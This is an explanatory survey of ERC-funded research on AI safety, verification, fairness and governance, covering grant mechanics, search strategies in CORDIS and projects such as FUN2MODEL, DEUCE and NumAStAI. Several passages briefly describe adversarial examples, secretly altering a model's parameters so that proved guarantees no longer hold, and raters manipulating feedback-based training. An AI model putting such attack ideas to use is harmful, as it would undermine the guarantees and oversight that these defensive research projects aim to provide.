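# European Research Council grantees working on safe, trustworthy and governed AI

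## How the ERC funds AI research and how to find its safety projects

The European Research Council (ERC) is the European Union's main funder of basic research in all fields. The EU set it up in 2007, and its budget for 2021 to 2027 is more than €16 billion, according to the ERC (2025). It funds projects that researchers devise themselves. A principal investigator holds the grant and leads the project. The host institution is the university or institute that employs the principal investigator and receives the money. It normally has to be in an EU country or a country associated with the EU's research programme. A Scientific Council of 22 researchers governs the ERC, sets its strategy and picks the reviewers.

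The ERC funds some projects on the safety, fairness or regulation of AI. It has no funding line for them, so anyone looking for them has to piece together records kept for other purposes.

### Grants and panels

For most of its history the ERC ran four main kinds of grant. Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants each go to one researcher, at an early, middle or established stage of a career. Synergy Grants go to two to four principal investigators who tackle one problem together. In 2026 the ERC added a fifth kind, the ERC Plus Grant, for single researchers whose plans are too big for the other schemes. The ERC (2026) sets these terms in its *Work Programme 2027*:

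| Grant | Who can apply | Maximum sum | Maximum length | Awards planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Researchers up to 10 years past the PhD | €1.5 million | 5 years | 373 |
| Consolidator | Researchers 5 to 15 years past the PhD | €2 million | 5 years | 296 |
| Advanced | Established researchers | €2.5 million | 5 years | 311 |
| Synergy | Groups of two to four | €10 million | 6 years | 48 |
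| ERC Plus | Leading researchers at any stage | €7 million | 7 years | 30 |

Applicants for the three individual grants can request up to €1 million in additional funding, or €2 million if they are moving to Europe. Synergy groups can request up to €4 million extra. A Starting Grant listed at €2 million is therefore not an error. Principal investigators who change jobs can ask to transfer their grant, so an old list may show a host institution that the researcher has since left.

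Applicants may propose work in almost any field, but the research must have an exclusively civil focus, which rules out building military systems. Applicants choose which panel of reviewers will judge their proposal. The ERC (2026) lists the chairs of 28 panels for that year's Advanced Grants: 11 in physical sciences and engineering, nine in life sciences and eight in social sciences and humanities. Computer science is panel PE6, and law and governance fall under SH2.

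For the three individual grants, a panel first reads a five-page outline and the applicant's CV. It keeps at most 44 proposals, reads them in full and interviews each applicant. It cannot fund only part of a proposal. The only criterion is excellence, by which the ERC mainly means how ground-breaking and ambitious the project is, and also whether the applicant can carry it out. Panels don't score usefulness to society separately, so a plan to make language models safer competes with a plan for faster databases on excellence alone.

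Researchers submitted a record 4,807 proposals for the 2026 Starting Grants, 22% more than the year before, and the ERC funded 421 of them, or 8.8%, at a cost of €705 million. These figures come from *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026), a notice by the UK Research Office (UKRO) in Brussels, which also cites an estimate of more than 2,700 jobs in the new teams, or about six per grant. A later ERC list (2026), dated 18 November, has 37 more names, which would raise the success rate to about 9.5%.

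The next round of Starting Grants looks harder to win. Applications rose by 60% to 7,710, according to The Brussels Times' *EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU* (2026). With 373 awards, fewer than one applicant in twenty would succeed. The European Commission has since announced another €700 million for the ERC, some of it for extra early-career grants, so the final success rate may be higher.

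With success rates this low, a topic's absence from the list of winners is weak evidence that nobody applied to study it. The ERC publishes only the winners' names, so a dozen good proposals on deception by language models could have failed without any public record.

In September 2026 the ERC announced that it would introduce an evaluation panel on the fundamentals of AI, noting that AI proposals already make up a significant share of those PE6 receives. Presumably AI proposals will then compete mostly with each other, and reviewers who know the field will judge them. The effect on safety research depends on whether those reviewers regard verification or alignment (getting a system to act as people intend) as fundamental. Projects in law and philosophy will probably stay with the social sciences and humanities panels.

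### What the ERC's portfolio studies count

The ERC's *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the usual source for the ERC's spending on AI, counts 1,048 AI projects among grants from 2007 to 2022. Their combined budget was about €2 billion, roughly 7% of everything the ERC funded in those years. The yearly share has been above 10% since 2015 and peaked at nearly 15% in 2021.

The ERC's *Foresight* (2023), a survey of the people behind almost the same set of projects, describes how staff identified AI projects. They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of all 14,829 ERC projects on file at the end of March 2023 for AI terms, which gave about 1,453 hits. They added projects that colleagues knew of or that an internal classification had flagged, then checked abstracts, reports and grant agreements. They removed at least 400 of the original hits, more than a quarter, and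 ended with 1,046 projects.

A project qualified if it developed AI, used AI or studied its effects, and the definition of AI was broad enough to include Bayesian statistics and search methods. Grantees in the survey described using AI to read old handwriting, forecast earthquakes and classify massive stars. The ERC counts this work as AI research, but none of it is safety research. The ERC also warns that the set of projects is incomplete. The €2 billion is therefore a fair indication of how much European basic science involves AI, but not of how much funding went into making AI safe.

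In a second study, *ERC Frontier Research for Artificial Intelligence in Health*, Nascimento, El Mjiyad and colleagues (2026) selected the 238 health projects from the larger set. These projects were worth about €450 million. They examined 59 of them more closely and wrote up 20 as case studies, partly from interviews. The researchers they interviewed worried about who is responsible for harm when an AI system contributes to a wrong decision about a patient, and did not know how to monitor tools that keep learning after doctors start using them. Other complaints were biased results from small datasets, too few rigorous validation studies, and opaque models where simpler ones would do.

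The ERC (2026) presented the study as evidence that its projects can support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. The claim has some merit, because the Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk and its requirements are close to the validation, good data and human oversight that interviewees asked for. But the Act does not apply to systems before they reach the market, so it doesn't cover many research prototypes. The study also reviewed the 59 projects' outputs and effects, such as publications, clinical studies, patents and policy impact, but a count of patents does not show whether a device is trustworthy.

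The foreword, by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, an ERC vice-president until the end of 2025, is more sceptical than the press notice. Gigerenzer recalls that electronic patient records in the United States were supposed to save $81 billion a year. But the RAND Corporation found in 2013 that costs had risen, partly because people had gamed the software to inflate bills. On this view, better algorithms will not fix a health system with bad incentives.

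### Finding the safety projects

Since neither study separates out safety, the search has to start from individual grants. The main tool is CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of the research it funds. A CORDIS record gives a project's acronym and full title, its grant number, start and end dates, the EU's contribution, the host institution, the type of grant and an abstract under the heading "Objective". Summaries of the project's reports and a list of its publications are added as the work proceeds. CORDIS is a reliable source for dates and sums, but it is less useful for identifying grantees because many records omit the principal investigator.

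The difficulty is vocabulary. Researchers write their abstracts to convince a panel in their own discipline, and few disciplines use the phrase "AI safety".

A search for "AI safety" can miss UnPrEDICT, a University of Oxford project led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, even though it is about as close to AI safety in the narrow sense as anything the ERC has funded. Its abstract uses the term "machine intelligence" instead. Reading through a list of titles would not help much either, because the full title, *Uncertainty and Precaution: Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats*, doesn't mention computers. A search for "machine intelligence", "catastrophic" or the project's acronym should work. The acronym may appear in a paper's acknowledgements, where papers from ERC projects normally give the grant number, which CORDIS also accepts as a search term.

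It is better, then, to run several searches with the words of each field:

- For mathematical and engineering work: "formal verification", "certified", "robustness", "safe reinforcement learning", "neural network" together with "guarantees".
- For experiments on models and users: "explainable", "interpretability", "algorithmic fairness", "privacy" together with "machine learning".
- For law, social science and philosophy: "algorithmic accountability", "automated decision", "trustworthy AI", "machine intelligence", "existential risk".

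Searches for single words return many irrelevant projects. A search for "safety" also returns projects on roads, food and medicines, and one for "alignment" returns genetics projects, where the word means lining up DNA sequences. Restricting the search to ERC grants removes the large industrial consortia that the EU funds under other programmes. The only reliable way to sort the remaining results is to read the abstracts, as the ERC's own staff found with their 1,453 hits.

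CORDIS also lags behind the awards, because a project has no record there until its grant agreement is signed. In the 2027 Starting Grant round, the ERC plans to inform applicants by 24 August 2027 and sign the agreements by 22 December. In the meantime, new projects can be found in the yearly result lists, which give the researcher's name, host institution at the time of application, country, acronym, title and panel, but no abstract, grant amount or start date.

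The ERC list of 18 November 2026 has 37 projects, and three in panel PE6 have an obvious connection with AI. Ilija Bogunovic at the University of Basel has AlgoAlign, on aligning large language models with people's differing values. Calvin Tsay at Imperial College London has CODA, on "certified and optimal" decision-making with AI systems. Adam Dziedzic at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany has DataProvenance4GenAI, on tracing the data behind generative AI. A search of the titles for "safety" would miss all three, but reading through the PE6 entries takes only a minute. From now on, readers will also have to look for the new AI panel's code. They will need the abstracts to learn what the projects will actually do, since "certified" in a title could mean a mathematical proof or something looser.

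### What the ERC's leaders have said about AI

ERC officials and members have said a good deal about AI since 2023. Almost all of it concerns AI as a research tool, such as whether AI was used to write or read a proposal and whether confidential text leaked. Very little concerns the risks that AI poses to people in general, though the two subjects are easy to confuse.

In October and November 2023, the ERC surveyed 1,034 grantees with AI projects, and 300 (29%) replied. They rated how likely the use of AI in science was to lead to various outcomes by 2030. Intrusive, manipulative or discriminatory uses, such as mass surveillance, were rated likely or highly likely by 79% of respondents, opaque and unrepeatable results by 71%, and misuse, such as creating biological hazards or lethal drugs, by 64%. 93% thought that science would need ethical guidelines for AI.

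These are worries about AI risk in a sense, but the question framed them as side effects of doing science. The survey had no question about people losing control of AI systems, so we can't tell from it how many grantees feared this. One respondent, Giulio Ruffini of the company Neuroelectrics, raised something like it unprompted, predicting that AIs would eventually "become a new species". By contrast, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely that AI would carry out a whole piece of research by itself by 2030. They answered within a year of ChatGPT's release, and their views may have changed since.

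On 1 December 2023, the ERC's Scientific Council took a position on the use of AI in preparing and evaluating proposals. In the current statement, last revised in March 2026 (ERC, 2023), the Council accepts that applicants use AI to find ideas, search the literature or polish their prose, but holds them fully responsible for the result. It forbids reviewers to use AI to evaluate proposals.

ERC president Maria Leptin told the news service Science|Business why the ERC allows applicants to use AI in proposals (*AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation*, 2024). Leptin said a ban would be "unpoliceable", and that the ERC does not ban Google searches or advice from colleagues either. Interviews would count for more, because applicants have to be able to explain their own work. Leptin also pointed out a gap in the confidentiality rules for reviewers, who could paraphrase a proposal to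 a chatbot and ask how original it was.

The minutes of the ERC's *101st plenary meeting* (October 2025) list AI misuse in reviewing among recent cases of misconduct, and record that the ERC still had no explicit guidelines for reviewers. At the same meeting, the Council decided not to make applicants declare their use of AI, although the Commission's guidance requires it.

The ERC issued its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), on 23 March 2026. Their two principles are that reviewers must not delegate the evaluation and must keep the proposal confidential. The first is stricter, because it applies even when a reviewer runs a model on a private computer where nothing can leak. The reviewer still may not ask it for a summary to save reading time, a first draft of the review, or a check on whether the review has missed something. Reviewers may use AI to correct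 their language or search for background on the topic. In principle, the guidelines close the gap that Leptin described, though it is hard to see how the ERC would catch someone who broke them carefully.

Helga Nowotny, a sociologist of science and president of the ERC from 2010 to 2013, wrote about AI's effects on society in her 2021 book *In AI We Trust*. She argues that people turn to predictive algorithms for control over the future and then start to behave as the predictions suggest, which helps the predictions come true and leaves less room for choice. The AI risk she describes comes from people deferring to forecasts, and is very different from the catastrophes that UnPrEDICT dealt with.

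Two current members of the Scientific Council work on these subjects. Giovanni Sartor, a legal scholar who has led an ERC project on law and AI, joined in 2022, and the Commission extended his term by two years from January 2026. Thomas Henzinger, a computer scientist who works on formal verification (mathematically proving that a model of a system always meets its requirements), joined in 2023. In October 2025 the Council asked both, along with Liselotte Højgaard and the ERC's ethics staff, to monitor developments in ethics. Henzinger will become one of three vice-presidents on 1 January 2027, with Luke O'Neill and Torsten Persson, according to News.at's *Zwei Austro-Forschende in künftigem ERC-Leitungsgremium* (2026). Leptin's successor takes over on 1 October 2027.

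## Mathematical proof: verifying learning systems and autonomous agents

Formal verification covers every case that a mathematical model of an AI system allows, whereas testing shows only how the system behaved in the cases somebody tried. At least seven ERC grants have funded formal verification, or closely related logic, for learning systems and autonomous agents. An eighth, from 2025, funds work on the numerical weaknesses of AI.

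| Project | Principal investigator | Grant | Host institution | Dates | EU contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUN2MODEL | Marta Kwiatkowska | Advanced | University of Oxford | Oct 2019 to Sept 2024 (planned) | €2,417,890 |
| DEUCE | Nils Jansen | Starting | Ruhr University Bochum | Jan 2023 to Dec 2027 | €1.5 million |
| LASSO | Kim Guldstrand Larsen | Advanced | Aalborg University | Nov 2015 to Apr 2022 | €2,493,750 |
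| RACE | Michael Wooldridge | Advanced | University of Oxford | June 2012 to May 2018 | €2,129,617 (Oxford's share) |
| FRAPPANT | Joost-Pieter Katoen | Advanced | RWTH Aachen University | Nov 2018 to Oct 2024 | €2,491,250 |
| WhiteMech | Giuseppe De Giacomo | Advanced | Sapienza University of Rome | Nov 2019 to Apr 2025 | €2,499,197 |
| REINS | Jan Broersen | Consolidator | Utrecht University | Mar 2014 to Feb 2019 | €1,968,057 |
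| NumAStAI | Des Higham | Advanced | University of Edinburgh | Award announced 2025 | Usual maximum €2.5 million |

Four of the sums come from copies of CORDIS data that Fabio Disconzi put online under the projects' full titles: *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning* (FUN2MODEL), *Learning, Analysis, SynthesiS and Optimization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (LASSO), *White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms* (WhiteMech) and *Responsible Intelligent Systems* (REINS). For LASSO and WhiteMech, the copies give end dates six months earlier than the CORDIS reports do. FUN2MODEL may also have run past its listed end date, since CORDIS lists papers from it dated as late as 2026. Its total includes €116,296 for the University of Birmingham. The University of Oxford gives the total as £2.4 million, which looks like the euro figure with the wrong currency sign.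 Sources also disagree on when RACE ended. MLZ's *Reasoning About Computational Economies* (2014), a library record, gives May 2018, but the University of Oxford's *Reasoning about Computational Economies* gives May 2017. De Giacomo has since moved to Oxford.

### Guarantees for neural networks

Kwiatkowska had already held one Advanced Grant, VERIWARE, from 2010 to 2016, according to the University of Oxford. FUN2MODEL starts from a known weakness of neural networks. Altering a few details in a picture of a traffic sign can make a network misread it, often with high confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Nobody can test every possible alteration, so a proof has to cover all of them at once.

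One way to do this is bound propagation, which sends ranges of values through the network instead of single values. For example, a neuron that computes x1 − x2 outputs 0.4 when x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2. If each input may shift by up to 0.1, x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and at most 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If the system decides "yes" whenever the output is above 0.1, no permitted shift can change the decision. If each input may shift by up to 0.2, the output can fall to 0 and the guarantee fails.

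A real network repeats this step through many layers, and the ranges get looser. Suppose another neuron computes x1 + x2, and the final output adds the two neurons. With shifts of 0.1, the second neuron lies between 0.6 and 1.0, so adding the ranges gives 0.8 to 1.6. But (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) equals 2 × x1, which lies between 1.0 and 1.4. The wider range is still correct, but it would raise a false alarm if the decision threshold were 0.9. The range is too wide because simple bound propagation doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same inputs. According to CORDIS, FUN2MODEL's algorithms draw on convex relaxation. Methods of this kind track some of these dependencies and so produce tighter ranges.

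The project also worked backwards, from a desired output to the inputs that produce it. In the example with shifts of 0.2, the yes/no guarantee fails, but the output stays above 0.1 for about 97% of the permitted inputs. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2024), by Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang and Kwiatkowska, describes a method that finds a region of inputs certain to give the right output and measures its size. The method is "anytime", meaning that a user can stop it early and still have a correct, if smaller, region. A software tool, PREMAP, followed in 2025. A figure like 97% is informative about random noise but much less reassuring against an attacker, who would look for the other 3%.

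The same methods can be applied to fairness. CORDIS lists *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022), by Elias Benussi and colleagues, among the project's papers. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, so the permitted shift becomes a difference between two applicants that should not affect the decision.

FUN2MODEL also studied Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Suppose the first neuron's output is multiplied by a weight that is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.2 with probability 0.1. With input shifts of 0.1, the lowest possible output is 0.2 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so a network drawn at random stays above the threshold of 0.1 with probability 0.9. The probability-weighted average of the two outputs never falls below 0.184, so a decision based on the average is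 safe even though one network in ten is not. FUN2MODEL developed methods to assess both the safety of a randomly drawn network and the safety of decisions based on the average. Real networks have far too many weights to enumerate like this, so the methods compute upper and lower bounds on the probability.

The project also studied Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how causes and effects depend on each other. It computed guaranteed limits on how far a model's conclusions can shift after an intervention, such as a hospital changing whom it admits.

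Kwiatkowska's group also studied when a system can efficiently learn to be robust, working with inputs made of ones and zeros. Their positive results needed assumptions about how the data are distributed and a limit on how much of an input an attacker may change.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Verifying an agent that acts repeatedly takes more than a bound on one output, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A requirement might be that the agent has at least a 0.99 probability of reaching the goal without crashing.

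For example, a delivery robot might have two routes. On the short one it crashes with probability 0.02, so it succeeds with probability 0.98, which is below the requirement. The long one has two stages, each with a crash probability of 0.004, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.996 × 0.996, or about 0.992, which meets the requirement. A model checker, a program that verifies models automatically, does this kind of calculation for much larger problems. It gives the goal a value of 1 and a crash a value of 0. For every other state, it averages the values of the possible next states under each action, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the highest average.

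A reinforcement learning agent starts without such a calculation. It tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward, so it may discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it. Ruhr University Bochum says this has kept the technique out of safety-critical uses. In DEUCE, Jansen aims to combine reinforcement learning with model checking. VERSEN's *ERC Starting Grant for Nils Jansen* (2022) announced the award in the Netherlands, before the grant moved to Bochum.

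According to CORDIS, realistic problems have too many states for verification, and many involve continuous quantities such as speed. DEUCE therefore tries to learn smaller models that keep only what matters for correctness. It also has to allow for probabilities that are not known exactly. If the crash probability on each stage of the long route could be as high as 0.006, the worst-case probability of avoiding a crash is 0.994 × 0.994, or about 0.988. The route then fails the requirement it met under the best estimate.

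A shield protects the agent while it is still learning. Before training, a model checker calculates how safe each action is in each state, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. During training, the shield blocks any action whose safety is below the threshold, and the agent must choose another. The robot in the example could never try the short route, but it could still learn the fastest way to drive the long one.

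Setting the threshold action by action lets risk accumulate. An agent that takes two separate risks, each with a 0.99 chance of safety, has only about a 0.98 chance of surviving both. A stricter shield blocks every action that might lead to a state from which the agent can no longer rule out a crash, but this can leave the agent very little to explore.

Shielding is harder when the agent doesn't know exactly where it is, as when a robot's camera cannot see round a corner. CORDIS lists a paper on this case, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), by Steven Carr, Jansen and colleagues. A cautious shield must reject an action that would be unsafe in any state consistent with what the agent has observed. In every version of shielding, somebody must supply a model of the dangers beforehand, and the shield cannot protect the agent from a hazard missing from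 that model.

Larsen's LASSO had put a similar combination to practical use some years earlier in cyber-physical systems, where computers control physical equipment. Its software, UPPAAL STRATEGO, combines symbolic verification with reinforcement learning to produce control strategies that are both safe and optimal. CORDIS lists applications to home automation, adaptive cruise control, traffic lights, drone fleets and missions for very small satellites.

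Cruise control shows how the two parts fit together. In an illustrative case, two cars drive at 20 metres per second, each can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the rear car's controller makes one decision per second. If the front car brakes fully, it stops after 50 metres. A rear car that holds its speed for one second before braking needs 70 metres, so it must start at least 20 metres behind. If it instead accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that second, it needs 81.5 metres to stop and a gap of at least 31.5 metres. With a gap of 25 metres, the safety calculation therefore rules out acceleration, and the learning algorithm can choose between holding speed and braking to save time or fuel.

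CORDIS reports that industry adopted the approach much faster than expected, with transfers under way in home automation and traffic control. This is good evidence that engineers found the tool useful, but measuring how much safer the resulting systems are would require accident or failure rates.

### Agents with their own goals

That calculation assumes the front car does the worst thing possible, which is sensible for an unknown driver but can be too pessimistic for agents with goals of their own. In RACE, Wooldridge asked which behaviours remain possible if every agent acts rationally in its own interest.

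Two robots arrive at a narrow bridge, and each can enter or wait. A robot gains 1 point by crossing, gets 0 for waiting and loses 10 if both enter and collide. Ordinary verification finds that a collision is possible because both robots can enter, but in that case each would have done better by waiting. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. There are two equilibria here, and in each one robot enters while the other waits, so they don't collide. CORDIS's *Reasoning About Computational Economies* calls the analysis of such equilibria "equilibrium checking". RACE worked out the mathematics, classified how hard the main problems are to compute, and produced a tool, EVE, that does the checking.

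If the robots can choose at random, there is another equilibrium in which each enters with probability 1/11, and they collide about once in 121 encounters. FUN2MODEL studied games like this, in which agents move at the same time and chance affects the outcome. Its PRISM-games tool finds equilibria and the strategies that lead to them.

When a game has several equilibria, the designer has to choose a criterion for ranking them, and no proof can settle which one to use. PRISM-games offers two criteria. Social welfare favours the highest total payoff, and social fairness favours equal payoffs. If one equilibrium gives two agents 6 and 2 and another gives them 3.5 each, the first is better by social welfare and the second by social fairness.

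Later versions of the framework can model agents that perceive the world through neural networks and see only part of it. These models are closer to real robots, but the analysis must also account for errors in perception.

People are not reliably rational, so FUN2MODEL built a model of human-like decisions and had volunteers play against a bot that used it. They played the trust game, a classic experiment in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back. The project also planned robot behaviour that still reaches its goal when agents act with a "trembling hand", meaning that they occasionally do something they did not intend.

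### Programs with coin flips, and machines that program themselves

Katoen's FRAPPANT project studied probabilistic programs, which look like ordinary computer programs but make some choices at random. They run in robots and self-driving cars and can learn from data. The United Nations has used them since 2018 to locate and classify seismic events, according to the CORDIS record of Katoen's follow-up grant.

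Even determining whether such a program stops is difficult. A program that flips a coin until it gets heads could run forever, but does so with probability zero. Other programs also stop with probability one but take infinitely long on average. For example, a gambler who starts with €1 and keeps betting €1 on fair coin flips against a bank with unlimited money goes broke with probability one, but the expected number of bets is infinite.

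An automated test can confirm that an ordinary program stops on a given input, if it does. CORDIS's *Formal Reasoning About Probabilistic Programs* explains that no automated test can do this for every probabilistic program. Checking whether a probabilistic program stops with probability one on a single input is as hard as checking whether an ordinary program stops on all inputs. FRAPPANT's tools can still determine whether many probabilistic programs stop with probability one.

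FRAPPANT proves what a program computes by reasoning backwards from the result. Suppose a program adds 5 to x with probability 0.8 and otherwise sets x to 0. The expected final value of x is 0.8 × (x + 5) + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8x + 4. This formula gives the answer for any starting value, so there is no need to run the program. Loops are harder because they repeat such steps an unknown number of times. The project devised a formal language that can express the exact condition needed at the start of a program for any claim it can express about the end. The project's verifier, Caesar, is semi-automated, so people still contribute to the proof.

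FRAPPANT contributes to AI safety indirectly, by offering tools for checking the code that surrounds or implements a learning system. According to CORDIS, such tools are needed because bugs easily occur and "hard guarantees are called for".

In De Giacomo's WhiteMech project, the machine wrote the program itself. The designer supplies a model of the environment and a task in linear temporal logic, which can express order and time, as in "never enter the wet area, deliver the parcel, and afterwards return to the charger". The system then searches for a strategy that completes the task however the environment behaves within the model. In effect, it plays a game against the environment, and a winning strategy is correct by construction. If conditions change, the system can compute a new strategy.

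WhiteMech used a version of the logic for tasks that end. As CORDIS explains, an agent with an endless task would reason once and then execute the same program forever. An agent with finite tasks can reason again after finishing each one. The project also studied "best effort" strategies for cases where no strategy can guarantee success.

In CORDIS's *Developing self-programmable AI devices*, De Giacomo contrasts these "white-box" systems with generative AI, whose "black-box nature" limits its use where mistakes have serious consequences. But he also thinks the two could be combined, with generative AI building the mathematical model of a room and WhiteMech's techniques then planning actions in it. The plan would come with a proof, but that proof would depend on a model nobody had proved correct.

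### Responsibility and the project leaders on AI risk

Broersen's REINS project aimed to make the question of who is responsible when a self-programmed machine causes harm precise enough for a computer to check. It used "stit" logic, short for "seeing to it that". In the simplest version, an agent sees to it that something happens if its choice guarantees the result, whatever everyone else does.

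At the narrow bridge, a robot can ensure that there is no collision by waiting. Entering does not by itself ensure a collision, since the other robot could have waited. If both enter, they bring about the collision jointly. The logic therefore distinguishes individual from shared responsibility, which a record of the accident alone does not. REINS aimed to add degrees of responsibility based on probability and to compare the results with a system of law.

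CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes the answers as initial. Tracing a bad outcome back to the designers with this method requires examining how a system forms its intentions, which the project assumed programmers write down as explicit symbols. The project left the programming to future work. REINS also proposed giving machines moral rules with exceptions, whose weights would change in response to "moral feedback" from the people around them. A large neural network has no such list of rules to inspect, so the method does not carry over directly to today's leading systems.

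The summary also says that warnings about AI taking over "have no ground" and vastly overestimate what AI will be able to do. According to the summary, the danger is that people overestimate machines and give them responsibilities they can't handle. The project's blog, Utrecht University's *Responsible Intelligent Systems*, complained that "doomsday philosophers" had never explained why an intelligence explosion should happen.

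AI has become far more capable since REINS ended in 2019, which counts against the forecast. The worry about delegation has held up better, because people may well delegate more as systems improve, and a system that is usually right is harder to supervise than one that often fails. The two dangers can also coexist, since trusting a capable system too much is one way people could lose control of it.

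Other project leaders have written about risk in more practical terms. De Giacomo warns that self-programming "carries significant risks" and calls for human oversight. Kwiatkowska cites examples on CORDIS of actual failures: a fatal accident with an Uber vehicle, Amazon's automated hiring system and a Microsoft chatbot. She presents provable guarantees as a route to "robust and beneficial AI". In LASSO's *Highest Recognition for Danish Professor's Quest for Better IT*, Larsen is concerned about the growing complexity of a world in which computers control physical processes everywhere. Jansen and Katoen justify their grants by the need for safe learning and for programs without hidden errors. Someone can accept all these reasons for verification without taking a side on whether AI threatens humanity.

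### Where the proofs stop

A proof about a model holds only under the model's assumptions. The cruise control calculation assumed that both cars brake at 4 metres per second squared. If the rear car hits ice and brakes at only 2, its braking distance doubles from 50 metres to 100 and it collides with the car in front, even though the proof is still valid.

The requirement can be wrong too. "Stay 5 metres from the car ahead" is easy to write as a formula, but there is no accepted formula for "do not mislead the user". One response is to have software infer requirements from examples of a system's behaviour. Daniel Neider and Rajarshi Roy survey this approach in *What Is Formal Verification Without Specifications?* (2024), which CORDIS lists under FUN2MODEL. It saves work, but a requirement inferred from flawed examples can reproduce the flaws.

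The problem is worse for language, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, whereas a small change in a picture's brightness rarely alters what it shows. In *The King is Naked* (2022), Emanuele La Malfa and Kwiatkowska considered what robustness should mean for text.

Larger networks are also harder to verify. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a permitted shift could make a neuron's value either positive or negative, an exact proof may have to consider both cases. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good algorithms avoid checking most of them, but the number to check can still grow exponentially in the worst case. Simple bound propagation needs much less computation, but in a deep network its ranges may become too loose to prove anything. Researchers can therefore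 verify in detail only networks far smaller than current frontier models.

Recent FUN2MODEL papers address this gap in several ways. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), Anton Björklund, Mykola Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska worked on faster backward analysis, which helps with larger networks. But faster algorithms alone are unlikely to close a gap of this size.

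Other work checks what a model produces without analyzing its internals. In *PyVeritas* (2025), Pedro Orvalho and Kwiatkowska use a language model to translate Python programs into C, for which good verifiers exist. A verifier then checks the C program, regardless of the language model's size. If the translation is wrong, a proof about the C program might not hold for the original. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also tested experimentally whether language models still understand code after changes that preserve its meaning.

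*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, concerns the training process. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of their answers, and a rater could misreport preferences to steer the model towards what they favour. A strategyproof method removes the incentive to do so. Such a result concerns the raters, so proving it does not require tracing each neuron. It also does not establish whether the trained model behaves well.

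One aim of Higham's NumAStAI project, according to CORDIS, is to find the conditions under which an attacker must eventually succeed, whatever the defender does. Engineers could use such a theorem to decide when to stop looking for a better filter and change the system instead. The project will also study whether attacks work better against categories that are rare in the training data, and how someone could secretly alter a model by changing a few of its parameters, so that guarantees proved before the change no longer apply.

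Computers round numbers to limited precision, and large AI models often use very low precision to save time and memory. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can therefore fail on a real machine if its safety margin is small. Higham also wants to explain why AI seems to tolerate rounding better than the standard worst-case theory predicts, and to find out whether an attacker could exploit it. The Maxwell Institute's *ERC Advanced Grant Success for Des Higham* (2025) lists the award as one of nine in mathematics in that round. CORDIS describes some of the proposed work as "highly speculative".

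## Experiments on models, data and users: explanation, fairness and privacy

At least eleven ERC grants support experiments on explanation, fairness and privacy in AI. Researchers can't prove mathematically that a loan applicant will understand why a bank's software turned them down, so they have to build explanations, check them against the software and test them on people. Fairness and privacy can be defined mathematically, but researchers need data to find out how far real systems fall short of the definitions.

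| Project | Principal investigator | Grant | Host institution | Dates | EU contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | Fosca Giannotti | Advanced | Scuola Normale Superiore, Pisa | Oct 2019 to Sept 2025 | €2,500,000 |
| ADIX | Francesca Toni | Advanced | Imperial College London | Oct 2021 to Sept 2026 | €2,500,000 |
| ExplainYourself | Isabelle Augenstein | Starting | University of Copenhagen | From Sept 2023 | Usual maximum €1.5 million |
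| FairSocialComputing | Krishna Gummadi | Advanced | Max Planck Society (Institute for Software Systems) | July 2018 to June 2023 | €2,487,500 |
| INTEGRATOR | Dirk Hovy | Starting | Bocconi University, Milan | Until at least Aug 2025 | €1,498,937 |
| imPACT | Michael Backes, Peter Druschel, Rupak Majumdar, Gerhard Weikum | Synergy | CISPA, Saarbrücken (coordinator) | Feb 2015 to July 2022 | €9,257,000 |
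| PersoNews | Natali Helberger | Starting | University of Amsterdam | Aug 2015 to May 2021 | €1,479,515 |
| Privacy4FMs | Franziska Boenisch | Starting | CISPA, Saarbrücken | Award announced 2025 | About €1.5 million |
| LLMpathy | Lucie Flek | Starting | University of Bonn | Award announced 2025 | €1.5 million |
| AlgoAlign | Ilija Bogunovic | Starting | University of Basel | Award announced 2026 | Usual maximum €1.5 million |
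| DataProvenance4GenAI | Adam Dziedzic | Starting | CISPA, Saarbrücken | Award announced 2026 | Usual maximum €1.5 million |

XAI began at Italy's National Research Council and later moved to Pisa. Its original end date was September 2024, according to *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, Fabio Disconzi's copy of CORDIS data on the site Opendata, web and dolomites. The same site gives July 2020 as the end date of PersoNews. For both projects, the table uses the later dates in the CORDIS reports. ADIX's dates come from Imperial College London's *Projects*.

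### Rules and counterfactuals from a black box

Giannotti's proposal for XAI, reproduced in CORDIS's *Justifying AI decision making*, starts with a wealthy friend who asked a bank for a credit card and got a very low limit. The teller couldn't explain why, so the friend went up to the executives and learned that an algorithm had lowered the score. A long investigation found that this was because the previous owner of the friend's house had bad credit.

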